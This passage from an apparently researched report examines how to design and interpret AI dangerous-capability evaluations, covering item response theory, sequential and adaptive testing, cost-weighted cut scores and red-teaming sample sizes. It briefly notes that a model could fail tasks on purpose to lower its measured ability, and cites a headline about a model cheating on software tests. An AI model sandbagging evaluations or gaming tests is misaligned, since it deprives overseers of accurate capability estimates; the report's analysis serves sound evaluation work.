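| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | Below |
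| Only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min | Below |
| Non-public tasks and the adjustment | 5 h 20 min | Below |

Three of the five analyses give the verdict "below", but this does not make the probability of "below" 60 percent, because the analyses are not random draws and anyone could change the count by adding similar versions. Readers need reasons to give one analysis more weight than another. For instance, equally steep curves best predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation. The adjustment for task lengths is much less certain, and METR warns against relying on its exact values.

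For Opus 4.6, METR found that the estimate generally stayed within the standard confidence interval under reasonable changes to the analysis. That interval often extends by a factor of two in each direction. For Sol, the choice of scoring rule moved the estimate far outside the standard interval. A reader could not have distinguished these two cases from the interval alone.

A developer that can bound a shift can widen the interval to match. Suppose a model scores 45 percent and the developer believes that weak elicitation lowered its score by 0 to 10 points. With two standard errors allowed in each direction, the model's score with good elicitation could be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent on a test of 100 tasks, and from 42 to 58 percent on a test of 1,000. With unlimited tasks, the range would still be 45 to 55 percent (own arithmetic). A cut of 50 percent lies inside all three ranges, so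 the developer would have to improve the elicitation, or find evidence that weak elicitation lowered the score by less than 5 points, before it could rule out that the model is above the threshold.

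## How can a test be made most precise at the threshold?

A developer can reduce chance error by adding tasks, but some tasks help much more than others. A task that every model near the cut score solves, or that every one of them fails, gives no evidence about which side of the cut a new model is on. The most helpful tasks are those a model exactly at the threshold would solve about half the time.

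### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory makes this idea exact with its common scale for a model's ability, θ, and a task's difficulty, *b*. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability of success depends only on the distance between the two:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds 50 percent of the time. The success rate rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88 percent at two units, and 95 percent at three. These probabilities form an S-shaped success curve when plotted against ability, and the curve is steepest where ability equals difficulty.

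The steepness determines how much a result reveals about the model's ability. Statisticians call this quantity the item information, and in the one-parameter model it is

information = P × (1 − P)

It is 0.25 when the model has an even chance and 0.045 when the task is three units too easy or too hard. As Eggen (1998), in *Item Selection in Adaptive Testing with the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, explains, the information from separate tasks adds up, and the total gives the standard error of the estimated ability:

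standard error = 1 / √(total information)

A test of 100 tasks with difficulty exactly at the cut provides 100 × 0.25 = 25 units of information about a model at the cut, so the standard error is 0.20. If the tasks are three units of difficulty away from the cut, the test provides about 4.5 units of information, and the standard error is 0.47. It would take about 553 of those tasks to match the precision of 100 tasks at the cut (own arithmetic).

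A test measures ability most precisely when the true score is near 50 percent. The earlier formula shows that the score also varies most there, but this is outweighed by how strongly the score responds to ability. On 100 tasks, the score varies by 5 points near an even chance, and one unit of ability changes it by about 25 points, so the error in ability is 0.20 units. Three units away, the score varies by only 2.1 points, but one unit of ability changes it by only about 4.5 points, so the error is 0.47 units (own arithmetic).

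Fuller versions of the theory also include a task's discrimination, *a*, which is how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The information then becomes a² × P × (1 − P), so a task with twice the discrimination gives as much information as four ordinary tasks if its difficulty is at the cut. Guessing lowers the information. If a model can guess right one time in four, as on many multiple-choice tests, a task at the cut gives 0.15 units instead of 0.25. A developer then needs about 167 questions to match the precision of 100 tasks that cannot be guessed (own arithmetic).

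### A ranking test spreads its tasks too widely

A public leaderboard has to rank everything from small free models to the strongest commercial ones, so it needs tasks at every level of difficulty, while a test for a capability threshold needs them at only one. The table (own arithmetic) compares two 100-task tests under the one-parameter model, one with every task at the cut and the other with difficulties spread evenly from six units below the cut to six units above.

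| Model's distance from the cut | Standard error, all tasks at the cut | Standard error, tasks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1 unit | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 2 units | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 3 units | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 4 units | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The spread-out test is only as precise at the cut as 33 well-placed tasks would be, so two-thirds of the effort is wasted. Concentrating the tasks at the cut reduces the probability of a wrong verdict from about 7.5 percent to 0.8 percent for a model half a unit away (own arithmetic).

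Concentrating a test's tasks near the threshold makes it less precise elsewhere. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) describes the same pattern in "peaked" tests for people, which are precise near the peak and much less so away from it. This hardly affects the verdict, because a model three units above the threshold is still more than six standard errors away from it. But a developer may also want to know how fast its models are approaching the threshold, and a concentrated test measures early, weak models badly. If the developer moves the threshold, or has both a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in the same field, it needs tasks at each level.

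Concentrating tasks near the threshold can also narrow the subject matter a test covers. Suppose a biology threshold covers planning, laboratory work and troubleshooting, but nearly all the tasks of the right difficulty concern troubleshooting. Choosing tasks only for the information they provide at the threshold would then produce a test that is precise but mainly measures troubleshooting rather than all three skills.

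### Few tasks at 16 hours

METR's time horizon is closely related to this method. METR's curve uses the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. This logarithm corresponds to difficulty, and the 50 percent horizon corresponds to ability. The most informative tasks are those about as long as the model's horizon.

METR had very few tasks near the time horizon it estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The estimate was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. When METR added the model to its chart on May 8, 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

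Five tasks are too few even if the model attempts each one several times. In METR's tests on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If Mythos Preview behaved similarly on 16-hour tasks, its success rate on five tasks would have a standard error of about 22 points with one run each and 19 points with the six runs that METR normally does. With 100 such tasks and six runs each, the standard error would be about 4 points. These standard errors are this report's own calculations and assume a 50% chance of success on the mixed tasks.

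The other 223 tasks also contribute to the estimate, but using them to estimate success at 16 hours and beyond depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A hypothetical threshold of 4 hours is well below the interval, so the test could show that the model had passed it. With a threshold of 20 or 40 hours, the test could not show whether the model was above or below it.

A threshold can also be set at a success rate other than 50 percent. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, suggests plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and taking the difficulty level where the curve crosses a chosen rate, such as 10 percent. Such a low rate makes sense for an attack that is easy to repeat. But a task with a 10 percent chance of success gives only 0.09 units of information, so a developer would need 2.8 times as many tasks as at 50 percent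 for the same precision. The developer could instead use tasks about 2.2 units easier, which the model would solve half the time, but would then have to rely on the curve to predict performance on the harder ones (own arithmetic, one-parameter model).

### Stopping when the verdict is clear

A developer can also use fewer tasks by not fixing their number in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald published the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1947. It suited the inspection of batches of goods, because inspectors can identify a very bad batch after a few items but need to check more items in a middling one. *The sequential probability ratio test in educational testing* (2008) traces its use in mastery testing to Ferguson, who applied it in 1969 to decide whether a student had mastered a subject. Test designers began combining it with computerized adaptive testing in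 1983, starting with Reckase. In 1990, Lewis and Sheehan used decision theory to choose small blocks of questions during the test.

The examiner first chooses two levels, one on each side of the cut. The range between them is the indifference region, where the examiner will accept either verdict. After each task, the examiner calculates how much more likely the results so far would be at one level than at the other, and stops the test once this ratio is large enough.

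Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and a developer wants to distinguish a success rate of 40 percent from one of 60 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error each way. A success is 1.5 times as likely at 60 percent as at 40 (0.6 / 0.4), and a failure is 1.5 times as likely at 40 percent as at 60. A success and a failure therefore cancel out, and only the difference between their counts matters. Wald's rule stops the test when the results are at least 19 times (0.95 / 0.05) as likely under one rate as under the other. A lead of seven gives a ratio of 1.5⁷, or about 17, and a lead of eight gives about 26, so the developer stops when successes lead or trail failures by eight. A test of fixed length would need about 65 tasks for the same error rates (own arithmetic).

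| True success rate | Average number of tasks in the sequential test | Wrong verdicts, sequential test | Wrong verdicts, 65 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 53 | 17% | 21% |
| 60% | 37 | 4% | 5% |
| 70% | 20 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

These figures are this report's own calculations, and those for models below the cut mirror them. At 60 percent, the sequential test uses about 43 percent fewer tasks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, report a similar reduction of up to 40 percent for models that truly lack an ability.

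Sequential testing saves no tasks for a model midway between the two levels, which needs 64 on average. Its successes and failures are equally likely, so a lead of eight can arise only by chance. About 18 percent of tests of such a model would take more than 100 tasks (own arithmetic). Sequential testing is therefore most useful for quickly classifying models that are clearly above or below a threshold, which leaves more of the budget for close cases.

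### What a maximum length does to the errors

Eggen notes in *Computerized classification testing with the Rasch model* that examiners in practice always set a maximum test length, because a test might otherwise go on for a very long time. Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011) simulated the effects of such a limit in *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, using the properties of 1,136 real exam questions. They allowed at most 50 questions per person and ran 10,000 tests at each of eleven levels of ability. Wald's test averaged about 28 questions for people far from the cutoff and 46.6 for people exactly at it.

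The 50-question maximum raised the error rate well above the intended 5 percent. Many tests reached question 50 without a clear result, so the examiner had to choose the more likely side, and 16 percent of people at the upper edge of the indifference region wrongly failed. Bartroff and colleagues brought this rate back to 5 percent by changing the rule for the final question, but the share of people at the lower edge who wrongly passed rose from 17 to 40 percent. Fifty questions were not enough to keep both errors at 5 percent, whatever the stopping rule. A fixed-length test with the same 5 percent limit on wrong failures passed 37 percent of people at the lower edge.

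Wald's test compares two fixed levels of ability, even if the person is far above both. Bartroff and colleagues instead compare the level that best fits the answers so far with the edge of the indifference region, so a very strong performance ends the test sooner. Their method reduced the average number of questions from 46.6 to 32.4 at the cut, and from 27.6 to 12.6 for the strongest people in the simulation, with error rates close to those of the fixed-length test.

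In a second simulation, each test had to cover three subject areas in set proportions, and no question could go to more than a quarter of test-takers. At the lower edge of the indifference region, these limits raised the average length from 34.7 to 37.9 questions and lowered the share of people who correctly failed from 59 to 48 percent. An AI developer faces similar limits because it wants to cover the whole threshold and avoid reusing its best tasks so often that they leak into training data.

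### At the cut or at the estimate?

A sequential test still needs a rule for choosing the next task. It can pick the task that gives the most information at the cut or at the current estimate of the examinee's ability. Spray and Reckase found the first rule more efficient for pass-or-fail decisions. Thompson (2007) points out in *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* that the first rule requires many tasks with difficulty near the cut, while the second requires tasks with a wide range of difficulty.

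In practice, it can make little difference whether questions are chosen at the cut or at the student's current estimate. Eggen simulated 5,000 students, each answering at most 40 questions from a pool of 250 mathematics questions. At the strictest error setting, both rules needed about 16 questions and classified about 95 percent of students correctly. At a looser setting, choosing at the cut saved about one question. This is likely because students near the cut also have estimates near it, so both rules give them similar questions, while students far from the cut finish quickly under either rule.

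Choosing tasks at the threshold may also help when testing for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails on purpose, its estimated ability drops, and a test that matches task difficulty to that estimate would move on to easier tasks. A test that stays at the threshold would keep presenting the tasks that matter, though the model could still fail them on purpose.

### Adaptive tests of language models

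Since 2025, researchers have applied adaptive testing to language models, mostly to save money. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six public benchmarks. They then tested six other models, each at between 61 and 94 points during its training. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, picks the most informative question at the model's current estimated ability, updates the estimate after the answer, and repeats.

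Hofmann and colleagues checked their results by using a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same kind of ability. With 10 questions per benchmark, the prediction was off by an average of 20.0 places when they chose questions at random and counted right answers, 14.1 when they estimated ability from random questions, and 10.1 when they estimated ability from adaptively chosen questions. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so choosing questions adaptively helps most when a test is short.

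The adaptive scores also fluctuated less from one point in training to the next. With 100 questions, a measure of this fluctuation was 6.1 for adaptive questions and 19.8 for random ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the adaptive method predicted ranks better and fluctuated less than random sampling with fifty times as many questions. Part of the benefit may come from avoiding faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 with wrong answer keys, while an adaptive set contained 0.01.

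Hofmann and colleagues also had the test stop automatically once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model, this took from about 20 questions early in training to over 80 midway. This rule suits ranking because it requires the same precision at every level of ability. For a capability threshold, the developer could stop much earlier when the model is far from the cut. One stopping rule that Thompson describes does this by continuing the test only while the confidence interval contains the cut.

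In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) extended Fluid Benchmarking to six safety tests, including WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology. They repeatedly set aside 10 models, estimated the properties of the questions from the rest, and checked whether a short adaptive test ranked the 10 in the same order as the full test. They required a rank correlation above 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Adaptive testing reduced the number of questions by at least 80 percent on every benchmark where this standard was attainable. On AIR-Bench 2024, the reduction was 99.9 percent, which leaves about six of 5,694 questions (own arithmetic).

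A rank correlation of 0.90 is too weak a standard for decisions at a threshold. If ten models form five neighbouring pairs and the short test reverses every pair, the correlation is still 0.94 (own arithmetic), so a model just below the threshold could easily change places with one just above it. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed sets of questions that reduce the sum of the standard errors across all the models in their sample. A developer could use the same procedure to minimise the standard error at the threshold instead, but neither study tested how often a short test places models on the correct side of a threshold.

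An adaptive test also changes what the score means, because it gives stronger models harder tasks. A weak model and a strong one may both solve about half of the tasks they receive. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which tested successive versions of a working AI agent, notes that the pass rate on the chosen questions need not match the pass rate on the whole benchmark. A cut of 50 percent on the full test therefore can't be applied to the adaptive pass rate. The developer has to convert the cut to the ability scale and compare it with the model's estimated ability.

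### Tasks that no model has solved yet

All of this depends on knowing how difficult the tasks are. Thompson writes that item response theory may need results from up to 1,000 people. Spagliardi and colleagues had only 29 models for WMDP-Bio. Even if the ability of all 29 had exactly matched a question's difficulty, the estimate of that difficulty would have a standard error of about 0.37 units (own arithmetic, one-parameter model). These errors partly cancel out over many questions, but an error shared by all the questions does not. If 100 tasks are all half a unit harder than the developer believes, every model's estimated ability will be half a unit too low, which is 2.5 times the standard error of a 100-task test concentrated at the cut.

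The problem is worst when the threshold is above what any existing model can do. According to Hofmann and colleagues, tasks that no calibration model solved all receive practically the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model quickly moves to these tasks, but the difficulty estimates don't show which of them are harder. They recommend updating the estimates regularly with results from new models, but a developer testing the first model to approach a threshold has to decide before those results exist.

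Human completion times avoid this circularity, because people can do tasks that no model has yet solved. But they are only a rough guide to difficulty for a model, since GPT-5 consistently succeeded on some tasks and consistently failed on others of similar length. Another option is to do without difficulty estimates. The sequential test with a lead of eight needs only a random supply of tasks that represent the threshold. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also offers a stopping method that needs no calibrated tasks, on the grounds that a calibrated set may not exist for new or safety-critical tests. The developer gives up the gain from choosing the most informative tasks, but avoids relying on doubtful estimates of their difficulty.

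Hard tasks are also expensive. Having three experts each spend 16 hours on each of 100 tasks to establish how long the tasks take would require 4,800 hours, or 120 working weeks (own arithmetic). Cheaper, easier tasks can be a reasonable substitute up to a point. A task three units too easy gives 18 percent as much information as one at the cut, so it is good value only if it costs less than 18 percent as much (own arithmetic). Using easier tasks also makes the estimate depend on the shape of the curve, which the developer cannot check without some hard tasks.

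Choosing tasks one at a time also makes a test slower. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory, but a full evaluation usually takes one to two weeks. If each attempt takes four hours, 64 attempts take almost 11 days in sequence and four hours if all run at once (own arithmetic). *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI tests, lists this delay and the difficulty of comparing models tested on different tasks among the drawbacks of adaptive methods. As a compromise, a developer can run tasks in batches of, say, 16 and check the stopping rule after each batch. This takes only a few rounds, though the developer may run up to 15 more tasks than necessary.

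## How should unequal costs of the two errors change the decision rule?

If a false negative does more harm than a false positive, a developer should treat some models as above the threshold even though they are probably below it. The ratio of the two harms determines how likely a model must be to exceed the threshold before the developer treats it as above.

Let *P* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, given everything the developer knows after the test. A verdict of "below" is wrong with probability *P*, and the error costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative. A verdict of "above" is wrong with probability 1 − *P*, and the error costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive. "Above" has the lower expected cost if (1 − P) × C_FP is less than P × C_FN, which gives the rule

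treat the model as above the threshold if P > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally costly, the developer concludes that a model has crossed the capability threshold when the probability that it has is above 50 percent. If a false negative is 20 times as costly as a false positive, that cutoff falls to 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

Suppose a model scores 45 on a test with a standard error of 5 points and a cut of 50. If the developer had no prior expectation about the true score, there is a 16 percent chance that it is above the cut. Suppose also that a false positive counts as 1 unit of loss and a false negative as 20. The expected loss is then 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 for the verdict "below" and 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 for the verdict "above" (own arithmetic), so the developer should apply the safeguards even though the score is below the cut.

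Manufacturers face the same choice. In *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), the best rule is to approve a production process only if its probability of falling short is at most the cost of a wrong rejection divided by the sum of the costs of a wrong rejection and a wrong approval. A guide from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2012) covers how to choose acceptance limits that balance the consumer's risk of getting a faulty item against the producer's risk of rejecting a good one.

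### The nominal cut and the working cut

The rule changes the score at which the developer acts but not the threshold. In *Some Thoughts on the Use of Decision Theory to Set Cutoff Scores*, van der Linden complains that testers often confuse the two. The standard applies to the true score and the pass mark to the observed score, and using one number for both amounts to assuming that the test has no measurement error. In this section, the nominal cut is the true score that corresponds to the threshold, and the working cut is the lowest observed score at which the developer gives the verdict "above", or flags the model.

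With a flat prior, which treats all true scores as equally likely before the test, *P* is Φ((score − nominal cut) / SE), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. A cost ratio of 20 puts the working cut where *P* is 4.8 percent, which is 1.67 standard errors below the nominal cut. The table shows other ratios for a nominal cut of 50 (own arithmetic).

| Cost of a false negative relative to a false positive | Bar for *P* | Working cut, in standard errors below the nominal cut | Working cut, 100 tasks | Working cut, 1,600 tasks |
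|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.97 | 45.2 | 48.8 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.67 | 41.7 | 47.9 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.33 | 38.4 | 47.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 34.5 | 46.1 |

The working cut falls slowly as the cost ratio rises because the tails of a bell curve are thin. Raising the ratio from 20 to 1,000 lowers the cut by only another 1.4 standard errors.

### The price in false positives

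A lower working cut catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the harmless ones. These are the probabilities of an "above" verdict at a cost ratio of 20 (own arithmetic).

| True score, relative to the nominal cut | Flagged at the nominal cut | Flagged at the working cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error above | 84% | 99.6% |
| At the cut | 50% | 95% |
| 1 standard error below | 16% | 75% |
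| 2 standard errors below | 2% | 37% |
| 3 standard errors below | 0.1% | 9% |

If true scores are spread evenly around the threshold, the lower cut produces more than twice as many wrong verdicts as the nominal cut, but their total cost is about 75 percent lower because nearly all of them are the less costly kind of error (own arithmetic).

Moving the cut does not make close verdicts more repeatable. Models 1.67 standard errors below the nominal cut now have an even chance of either verdict. For a model one standard error below the nominal cut, the probability that two tests agree falls from 73 to 62 percent (own arithmetic). A reversal matters less there, because the model is truly below the threshold and the only possible error is a false positive. *The internal and external optimality of decisions based on tests* argues that expected loss should replace consistency as the measure of a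 decision procedure. A developer that declared every model to be above the threshold would have perfect decision consistency, but would pay for safeguards on every harmless model.

Adding tasks reduces the false positives caused by setting the working cut below the nominal cut. The cost ratio changes the verdict for scores between the two cuts, a band that is 8.3 points wide on a test of 100 tasks and 2.1 points wide on a test of 1,600. A model with a true score of 45 has a 75 percent chance of a false positive on 100 tasks, 37 percent on 400 and 1 percent on 1,600, while the developer still catches a model exactly at the nominal cut 95 percent of the time (own arithmetic). If a model scores in the band, the developer can also keep testing before deciding, as in a sequential test.

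More tasks help less if the score may also be too low for reasons other than chance. Suppose weak elicitation lowered the score by between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely. The working cut on 100 tasks then drops from 41.7 to about 35, and even with unlimited tasks it would be 40.5 (own arithmetic).

Shifting the working cut allows only for errors in the present test, whereas a safety buffer allows for capability gains before the next one. The buffer is needed because developers can't run evaluations constantly, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out. A developer that uses the same few points for both purposes is underprotected against either test error or capability gains.

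### What the two errors cost, and who pays

| Who bears the cost | False negative | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A higher risk of an attack or accident with many victims | Later or weaker benefits from the model, for example in medicine |
| Users | Little direct cost | Delays, and harmless requests that filters block |
| The developer | Liability, lost trust and emergency measures after release | Unnecessary safeguards, a later release and customers lost to rivals |

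*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the harms governments risk when deciding whether to sign a proposed treaty against further progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing could lead to human extinction, while wrongly halting could deprive a country of economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits and leave it behind countries that do not stop. The stakes of a single threshold verdict are usually smaller on both sides, since a false positive normally leads to extra protection for one model rather than a halt.

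The developer bears much of the loss from a false positive, but the public bears most of the loss from a false negative. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set the ratio of false-negative loss to false-positive loss too low, even if it estimates those losses honestly.

The cost of a false negative is also much lower than the cost of a catastrophe, because most unprotected models would not lead to one. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion in damage, an unprotected model above the threshold has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to one, and safeguards would prevent half of these attacks. A false negative then costs $50 million on average. If unnecessary safeguards cost $2.5 million, the cost ratio is 20. But nobody knows the chance of an attack to within a factor of ten. At 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 2 and the working cut on 100 tasks is 47.8, and at 1 in 100, the ratio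 is 200 and the working cut is 37.1 (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

No single cost ratio fits every threshold. Blocking some questions about pathogens costs less than delaying a whole model, so a verdict that triggers only blocking justifies a higher ratio. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for later decisions before the risk assessment begins. This matters for the cost ratio because a developer that has already seen a score of 42 can get either verdict by choosing a ratio of 15 or 20.

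### Deciding when the ratio is uncertain

The developer doesn't always need an exact cost ratio. Van der Linden describes a robustness region, the full set of assumptions under which the same decision remains best. For a single score, the boundary of this region is a break-even ratio, at which both decisions are equally good (own arithmetic, assuming 100 tasks, a nominal cut of 50 and a flat prior).

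| Observed score | Probability of being above the threshold | "Above" is the better verdict if a false negative costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 34% | 1.9 times as much |
| 45 | 16% | 5.3 times as much |
| 42 | 5.5% | 17 times as much |
| 40 | 2.3% | 43 times as much |
| 35 | 0.1% | 740 times as much |

If the people involved agree only that the cost ratio is between 10 and 100, they can still flag a model that scores 45 and clear one that scores 35. They need to settle the ratio or test further only for scores between about 38 and 43.

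The developer's expectation before the test also moves the working cut. For a ratio of 20 and a prior standard deviation of 10, the cut is 38.2 if the developer expected a true score of 60 and 45.7 if it expected 30 (own arithmetic). van der Linden describes this effect in schools, where strong groups get a low pass mark and weak groups a high one. A low pass mark benefits students, but for AI models it means that a developer whose earlier models were capable has to flag the next one on weaker evidence, which seems right. Requiring stronger evidence when the developer expects a low score is riskier, because the developer chooses its own prior.

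A minimax rule needs no prior because it chooses the cut with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Van der Linden notes that a tester can calculate this cut before anyone takes the test, because it does not depend on how true scores are distributed. In this example, the worst case for a false negative is a model exactly at the nominal cut, and the worst case for a false positive is a model just below it. These two models have almost the same true score, so the test flags both with about the same probability, *f*. The larger of the two expected losses is smallest when they are equal, which happens when (1 − f) × 20 = f × 1. This gives an *f* of 95.2 percent and again a working cut 1.67 standard errors below the nominal one (own derivation). A developer can therefore defend this cut without claiming to know how capable the model was likely to be.

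### Assuming danger until the evidence shows otherwise

An ordinary statistical test starts by assuming that there is no effect and rejects that assumption only if the data would be improbable were it true. For a capability threshold, the equivalent assumption is that the model is below it. With a nominal cut of 50, a standard error of 5 and the usual 5 percent limit, the developer would then conclude "above" only from a score of about 58 or more. If the developer instead starts by assuming that the model is above the threshold, it would conclude "below" only from a score of about 42 or less. A score of 45 isn't enough to reject either assumption, so the verdict depends on which one the developer starts with.

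The cost rule favours the second assumption when false negatives are worse than false positives. A 5 percent limit on wrongly clearing a model at the threshold corresponds to treating a false negative as 19 times as bad as a false positive, and a 1 percent limit to treating it as 99 times as bad (own arithmetic, assuming a flat prior). A developer that uses one of these conventional limits has implicitly chosen how to weigh the two errors.

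*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this allocation of the burden, which it calls affirmative safety. Developers would have to show with evidence and structured arguments that a model is safe, instead of waiting for others to find failures after release. *Safety Cases* (2024) considers one such argument, that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, potentially strong, but cautious only if the developer shows a large margin of safety. There is reason to require a margin even for GPT-2, which is weak by later standards and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because later improvements such as better scaffolds could make it more capable. The argument also becomes less useful as AI advances, because systems that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, and no accurate test could then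 show otherwise.

As Barnett and Thiergart argued, tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer cannot meet a literal burden of proving that an ability is absent. In practice, a developer can show only that the ability does not appear above a stated rate under stated conditions, with a stated risk of error.

### How many clean trials show that an ability is absent?

Suppose a dangerous task counts as within a model's reach if the model succeeds at least 1 percent of the time. This may seem a low bar, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the model fails every one of *n* independent trials, the developer can exclude a success rate of *p* or more at 95 percent confidence once

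(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Excluding success rates above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 trials without a success. The "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success, gives nearly the same answer. Thirty such trials exclude only rates above 9.5 percent, and excluding a rate of 0.1 percent takes almost 3,000. A single success raises the number needed for the 1 percent limit from 299 to 473 (own arithmetic).

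A safe model can also fail this test. If its true success rate is 0.2 percent, well under the limit, it has a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing (own arithmetic). To clear such models reliably, a developer needs to run more trials and allow a few successes.

Under Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's approach, a developer who claims that a model lacks an ability has to reject the hypothesis that its success rate is at or above a safety limit. They applied their tests to published results and found that several widely cited reports of a missing ability were underpowered, with too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

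They also provide corrections for testing several abilities at once. If a developer tests ten abilities and allows a 5 percent risk of error for each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one could be far above 5 percent. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by ten. Ruling out a 1 percent success rate for each ability then takes 528 clean trials instead of 299 (own arithmetic).

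### No significant difference is not evidence of safety

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply similar reasoning to experiments that measure harmful uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as web search. Uplift is a ratio, so an uplift of 5 means that people do five times as well with the model. They say researchers should design experiments to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

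Behavioural scientists commonly accept an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the planned size (80 percent power), so they miss such an effect one time in five. Raising power to 95 percent takes about two-thirds more participants (own arithmetic), but it only lowers the miss rate to 5 percent, equal to the false alarm rate. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a false negative is the costlier error, so their reasoning would support even higher power or a more tolerant limit on false alarms.

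When an experiment finds no significant uplift, the recommended next step is an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is small enough to ignore. Suppose uplift is measured as a ratio, where 1 means no effect, and anything below 2 is acceptable. An experiment that estimates 1.4, with a 90 percent interval from 0.8 to 2.5, finds no significant uplift but can't rule out an unacceptable one. A larger experiment with an interval from 1.1 to 1.8 finds a significant uplift and shows that it is acceptable. The first result is the worse basis for clearing a model, although a report could summarise it as "no significant difference". For safety, only the upper end of the interval matters, so the equivalence test needs to check only that end.

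Vaccaro and colleagues advise against strict corrections for multiple comparisons. Their advice is consistent with the correction for ten abilities above because both make it harder to clear the model, which is the cautious choice. Their experiments start by assuming no uplift, so a strict correction would make danger harder to detect. The tests of absence instead assume that the ability is present, and a strict correction makes it harder to declare the model safe.

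### What red-teaming can establish

Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output, often with a standard set of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines eight such sets and related safety tests. If one model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts and an improved model to 0.5 percent, the chance that a test detects the improvement ranges from 14.9 percent with 250 prompts to 59.3 percent with 2,100. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 3,679 prompts for each model.

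Setting an upper limit on one model's harmful rate is much easier than comparing two models, because in a comparison both results contain chance error and the difference to detect is only half a percentage point. Seven of the eight sets have at least the 299 prompts needed to exclude a harmful rate of 1 percent if no harmful responses are found. A developer could therefore have enough evidence to clear a model at the 1 percent level but too little to claim that it is safer than its predecessor. These figures rest on assumed rates of harm, and the eight sets measure different things, so the figures describe the size of the tests, not their quality.

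The paper also derives the strength of evidence that a cost ratio demands. The result has to favour the safe hypothesis by a factor of at least

cost ratio × prior odds that the model is unsafe

If clearing an unsafe model is 20 times as bad as holding back a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be either before testing, then a clean result (no harm on any prompt) justifies clearing it only if that result is at least 20 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If an unsafe model does harm on 1 percent of prompts and a safe one on 0.5 percent, this takes 595 clean prompts (own arithmetic). If clearing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad, it takes 915, or 9,204 if both rates of harm are also ten times lower. For very rare harms, no practical number of prompts is enough.

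A developer can get much stronger evidence from a better test. Suppose experts running a complete campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign then makes a safe model nine times as likely relative to an unsafe one, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harmful rate of 0.1 percent. Two independent failures give a factor of 81, more than enough to reach a ratio of 20 from even odds (own arithmetic). If the experts would also succeed against 85 percent of safe models, five failures give a factor of less than 8. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore of little use unless the developer also knows the rate for safe ones. The developer can measure the rate for unsafe models on a reference model known to have the ability, but the paper found that laboratories almost never report such a rate.

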